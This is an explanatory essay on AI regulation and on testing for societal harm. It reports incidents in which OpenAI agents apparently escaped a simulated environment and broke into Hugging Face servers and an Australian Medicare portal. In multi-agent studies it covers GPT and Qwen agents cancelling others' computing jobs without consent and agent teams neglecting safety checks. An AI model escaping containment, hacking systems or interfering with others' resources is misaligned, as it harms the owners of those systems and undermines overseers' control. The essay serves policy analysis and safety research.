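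A company may show more to a research institute it cooperates with than to an inspector who can fine it, and the Institute's expertise has attracted developers who had no obligation to work with it. The committee wanted to preserve this cooperation while adding legal powers. It recommended combining targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

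The international part may be the most important for internal use. The committee acknowledged that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond Britain's legal reach. Parliament could make access to the British market conditional on good containment, but it would struggle to inspect a training run in California for a model that will never be sold in Britain.

### The European research exemption

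The European Commission can now evaluate models and fine their developers, but it is unclear whether those powers cover a failed experiment. By mid-October 2026, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought the AI Act did not cover such testing at all.

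Their argument relies on Article 2 of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption sensibly lets a university or company try out an idea without first completing the paperwork for a commercial product, since most experiments never affect anyone outside the laboratory.

Article 2 does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials of a system outside a simulated environment. An OpenAI agent reached Hugging Face's live servers, but OpenAI had planned to keep its agents inside a simulated environment. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exemption covers an accidental escape but not a careful public trial. The wording may require that result, though it would be strange for a safety law.

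The Commission's position looks stronger for Sol than for the internal research model. Sol was already on general release during most of the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the model's behaviour came before it reached the market. The research model was more dangerous, but OpenAI never meant to sell it. If the exemption applies fully, a developer would have fewer duties under the Act for the model that did most of the damage. Ordinary laws against hacking would still apply to both models.

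### What Australia's proposed law could have changed

Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) reported that developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and notify the government rapidly of incidents. The Medicare break-in strengthened the case for the legislation. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response.

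According to a timeline published by Information Age, the agent entered the portal on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. At least 29 of the 83 days between the break-in and the email passed after OpenAI knew about the incident. A rule like New York's 72-hour deadline could have removed most of those 29 days.

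The other 54 or so days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and a deadline that starts when a company discovers a problem wouldn't have shortened that delay. A company that monitors its experiments poorly would have less to report and could still comply. An incident law therefore needs to require monitoring as well as notification.

The Australian government also lost time. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it.

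### A waiting period before internal use

Governments could also require a fixed wait between the end of training and a model's first use by staff. The usual delay comes later, before public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes that delay unless the developer also delays further development and internal use. One of its examples is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release for four months when the essay appeared. During such a delay, a company's employees can use the model to build its successor, while most outsiders can't examine it or learn to defend themselves against it.

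A fixed testing period would give independent testers time they now rarely get. The EU Code and AEF-1, an evaluators' standard that miclchen quotes, both suggest at least 20 working days for substantially new systems. If a law required that much testing time before staff could use a system, a company couldn't shorten the tests just because its researchers were impatient to start.

The slowdown would depend on how much each model helps to build the next. Suppose a developer produces a new model every three months and needs each one to start work on its successor. A four-week wait would stretch the cycle to about four months, so it would produce three generations a year instead of four. Supporters of a slower pace might count this as a benefit. But if only some countries adopted the rule, developers elsewhere could use the extra time to catch up or move ahead.

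Making staff wait for the best model would also slow safety work. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and staff would have to defend their systems with an older model while they waited. Limited internal use also exposed faults in OpenAI's long-running model that its standard tests had missed. A complete month-long ban on staff use would delay such discoveries, and outside testers working under artificial conditions might not make them.

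Developers often produce many versions of a model, so it doesn't always have a clear completion date. If every small update restarted the waiting period, staff might never use a current model, but a developer could avoid a rule limited to major models by describing a large advance as an update. The EU's exemption for "similarly safe" models raises a similar problem.

A conditional rule seems better than a fixed wait for every model. The rule could require a developer to show, before staff use a model, that its containment had withstood a serious attack, that monitoring worked and that outsiders had tested any major new ability. Small groups could then use the model under close supervision while testing continued. A minimum wait of 20 working days might still make sense after a large jump in ability, when existing tests are least likely to be adequate.

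Rules of either kind would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in if they had applied only after training ended. The agents left their first message on 12 May, while OpenAI was still training them.

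## Proposals to test for harm to society as a whole

A model could pass every safety test, never escape its developer's computers, and still harm society once enough people and institutions relied on it. Officials might slowly lose the skill to make decisions without it, or thousands of organisations might make the same mistake in the same week. Such harm depends on who adopts the model, how they use it and how everyone else responds. None of this happens before the developer decides whether to release the model, so nobody can test for the harm itself, but testers can look for some of its causes and simulate parts of the process on a small scale.

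### Three layers of testing

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes three layers of evaluation: the model's capability, its use by people, and its effect on wider systems such as the economy or public institutions. The approach borrows an idea from safety engineering. Engineers used to check each part of a system separately and add up the results, but this works less well when software and people interact freely, because the whole can cause harm even when every part does its job.

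Suppose a government agency uses a model to help decide disability benefit claims. At the capability layer, testers could give the model old claims with known outcomes and count its errors. They could also compare its errors for claimants who write in different dialects, and check whether it flags files that lack evidence. A developer could do all of this before release.

At the human interaction layer, testers could give caseworkers files with the model's recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong, and count how many mistakes the caseworkers catch. Six months later, the testers could switch the model off and see whether the same caseworkers still decide claims as well as before. Only the first test could be completed before a release.

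At the systemic layer, researchers would study the agency and the people who depend on it. They might ask whether the agency could still process claims if the model went offline, or whether appeals had fallen only because nobody could explain decisions any more. Suppose caseworkers and the model each wrongly reject 2% of valid claims. Caseworkers make different mistakes from one another, so a claimant wrongly rejected by one has a good chance of winning an appeal heard by another, but if the same model handles both the claim and the appeal, the claimant will probably lose again. A capability test would miss this difference because it would measure the same 2% error rate for the caseworkers and the model.

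Weidinger and colleagues make developers mainly responsible for testing a model's capabilities, and companies that build products on the model mainly responsible for studying how it is used. They think governments and other outsiders are often best placed to study systemic effects. This division makes sense, but the developer still decides whether to release the model, usually before the outsiders have any evidence.

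### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Dependence on AI in one agency would be a local problem. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how many such problems could add up to a catastrophe. The paper contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly takes over, with an "accumulative" one. The accumulative argument has four premises:

1. Many different AI systems each do limited damage, such as a wave of fraud or job losses in one industry.
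2. The damage spreads through connections between the economy, politics and the military.
3. Separate problems make one another worse.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself, until a fairly small shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets then crash, having already been made unstable by AI trading. Years of faked videos and propaganda have left people too distrustful to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

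Developers already test for the cyberattack in this story, but not for the weakness in society that makes it fatal. A threshold for hacking ability therefore depends on an unstated assumption about how well society could recover. The same ability might be tolerable in a healthy country but disastrous in a weakened one.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections, one of which is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered, so the example supports the second premise much better than the fourth.

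The other objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity realistic and a reason to build better monitoring and simulations. That is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't yet provide a test. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to work out which early signs would show that a society was close to the threshold.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

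Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a quieter process, in which institutions keep running but stop serving people. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve human interests, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
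3. If AI does more of that work, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If these systems drift far enough together, people could permanently lose the power to affect what happens, and might eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

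The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government to "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed mainly AI companies and used AI for administration and policing might have as little reason to respond to its citizens.

The benefits agency example shows how this could happen without a faulty model. A caseworker can use discretion in an unusual case or refuse an unlawful order. A model that replaced the caseworker and followed instructions perfectly would remove that check, yet it would get a perfect score on a test of obedience. Kulveit and colleagues stress that institutions can drift even when each AI system does what its operator asked.

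The paper argues that people might not be able to stop this even if they noticed it, because companies and countries that held back would lose out to competitors, and because using one institution to fix another can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost work to AI, those people depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

Pensioners are one counterexample to the idea that political power requires work. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But they live in states that still need everyone else's work, so their position may not show what would happen if states needed nobody's labour.

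Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the accounts of slow catastrophe by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict and describe only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that people interpret new technologies, fight over them and form movements, which can slow or reverse a trend. The objection is somewhat unfair, since Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for partial recoveries and Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, though mostly as a stopgap. But neither account gives much weight to the kind of resistance Jedlička expects, such as the lawsuits, bills and parliamentary inquiry of 2026.

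Jedlička's alternative is that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives. No test of a model could detect that danger, because it comes from people's beliefs about models that don't exist yet.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of gradual disempowerment, in which widespread AI use leads to job losses and people can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen "downstream", in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

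Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that fit this conclusion, including AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. Governments could collect such figures, but a developer couldn't get them by testing a model. The figures would also be hard to interpret. If AI made 60% of a company's major decisions, its managers might have gained a useful tool or lost control of the company. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell these apart as an open research question.

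### How many people a trial would need

Even a clearly defined harm may be too small for a trial to detect. Weidinger and colleagues warn that small experiments can miss slight effects that become important when a whole population uses a product.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose researchers suspect that using an assistant lowers people's trust in the courts by one point on a scale from 0 to 100. People's answers have a standard deviation of 25, so they vary far more than the effect the researchers are looking for. The researchers assign people at random to use the assistant or not, and want an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need in each group is:

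n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 1² = 9,800

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, half a point requires four times as many people. Other choices also change the number:

| Design | People per group |
|---|---|
| One-point effect | 9,800 |
| Half-point effect | 39,200 |
| One-point effect, with opinions also measured beforehand (correlation of 0.8 between the two answers) | About 3,500 |
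| One-point effect, with whole workplaces of 50 people assigned together (correlation of 0.05 between colleagues) | About 33,800 |

Measuring opinions beforehand greatly reduces the number of participants the trial needs. But a trial that assigns individuals to groups can miss effects that spread between colleagues. Assigning whole workplaces captures some of those effects, but would require about 680 workplaces in each group. By comparison, the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion had only 3,160 participants in total.

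### Simulating groups of agents

Groups of AI agents are easier to study before release, because researchers can run the same simulated workplace dozens of times. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to build software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% at $4,000 each already came to $1,080 per patient averaged over all 100. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice, and typically ran each arrangement about 30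 times.

Teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. The pattern reversed on a second task, recommending news articles, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour on one task from tests of the single agent or from the team's results on the other task.

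Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group assumes a problem is someone else's job. On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice harm or try to fix it, and these three behaviours statistically explained 84% of the gap. The explanation worked less well for the news task. Group chats and reviews of one another's work didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

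The study used only Claude models, and another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour. It also treated the single agent's choice as correct, which is debatable when the two goals conflict, but the gap doesn't depend on that judgement.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a situation closer to ordinary life, in which each person has an agent of their own and all the agents need the same resource. They ran 77 scenarios with up to five models, and compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5:

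| Setting | Measure of success | One coordinator | Separate agents that could talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | Value of code merged in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients seeking urgent appointments, with details spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |
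| Friends sharing an order or booking | One person's special request met | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

The agents failed for different reasons in different settings. As groups sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents placing a shared order often did so before reading a message about someone's request. Of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, 73% succeeded when the researchers blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block.

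A high group score could also hide bad behaviour. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's computing jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a developer that measured only total output might have rewarded the interference.

The gap between teams and coordinators depended on the instructions. With better instructions, Opus 5 teams in the clinic succeeded 95% of the time across all the scenarios, compared with 84% for the coordinator. But Paliskara and colleagues point out that there may be nobody who can give such instructions when strangers' agents meet. A single coordinator also has disadvantages outside a laboratory, because it would need access to everyone's private requests and would have power over all of them.

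Groups can also fail because their members are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services that could together complete eight jobs. In tests of the Sol and Gemini models, the agents in a group received either the same random number or different ones. Groups given different numbers wasted markedly less, even though agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate either way. Measuring the average agent would therefore not reveal the problem. OpenAI warned in 2023 of a similar problem on a larger scale, in which banks all rely on the same model.

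Developers could add experiments like these to their release tests, though they take a lot of computation. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once with an Opus 5 team processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The experiments also leave out voters, courts, trade unions and most of the resistance that Jedlička describes, so they can show that groups of agents neglect shared problems, but not how a country would respond.

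### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption behind much pre-release testing that a model can be safe or unsafe by itself. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. An accountant or a fraudster may use a model to write an email asking a customer to check an invoice, and the model may have no information that shows which of them is using it. On this view, the better defences are outside the model, in email filters, bank checks and the habits of recipients.

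*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar contrast between professions. Safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. People who work on the safety of large language models usually study dangers that don't depend on a particular use, such as whether a model could evade human control.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings. The experiments with agents support this position. Srinivasan and colleagues changed how safely the same model behaved by reorganising its team, which counts against the view that a model is safe or unsafe by itself. But Opus 5 left other people's jobs alone in a situation where GPT and Qwen agents did not, so the choice of model mattered too.

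*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For the benefits agency, resilience might mean keeping trained caseworkers and a procedure that works without AI. That would protect claimants from any developer's bad model, including one that nobody had tested. But it would be expensive even in years when nothing went wrong, and managers would be tempted to cut it under the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Resilience helps less against an engineered pandemic, where preventing the first release of a pathogen matters far more than recovering well.

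### Alternatives to testing before release

If much of the evidence can appear only once people use a model, someone has to collect it then. Each of the main methods would give the benefits agency different information:

| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Whether caseworkers accept more recommendations without checking them as months pass | It rarely proves what caused a change, and some claimants have already suffered |
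| Staged release | Whether offices with the model do better than similar offices still waiting for it | A few offices may not show what happens when every office and claimant uses AI |
| Impact assessment | Beforehand, who might lose out; afterwards, whether jobs, appeals or inequality changed | Early answers are partly guesses, and later ones may come too late to change the model |
| Research access to usage data | Whether many agencies are making the same mistake | Companies hold the data, which may contain private or commercially sensitive details |

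Staged release gives the best evidence about causes because it creates a comparison group, which disappears once everyone has the model. It works only if the agency chooses the first offices at random, or at least finds similar ones to compare them with. The agency must also measure the harm in question, which OpenAI did not do in its limited release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Monitoring is better suited to detecting slow changes in skill. Weidinger and colleagues cite research that found changes in Go players' skill and style of play after they had practised with an AI teacher. An agency could similarly compare caseworkers' unaided decisions from year to year.

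Research access matters because no agency can see the whole pattern of harm, and companies lack a strong reason to look for it. The EU Code gives some researchers free access to models after release, but this access doesn't show them how millions of other people use the models. Kasirzadeh goes further and proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one part of society and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks that no single bank can see.

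All these methods face what Weidinger and colleagues call Collingridge's dilemma. A technology is easier to change when it is evaluated early, but less is known about its effects then. A developer and its customers can reduce the problem by making some decisions before release. For example, the developer and the benefits agency could agree which records to keep, who may study them, and what result would make the agency return to human decisions. The agency could do so only if it still had caseworkers to make those decisions.
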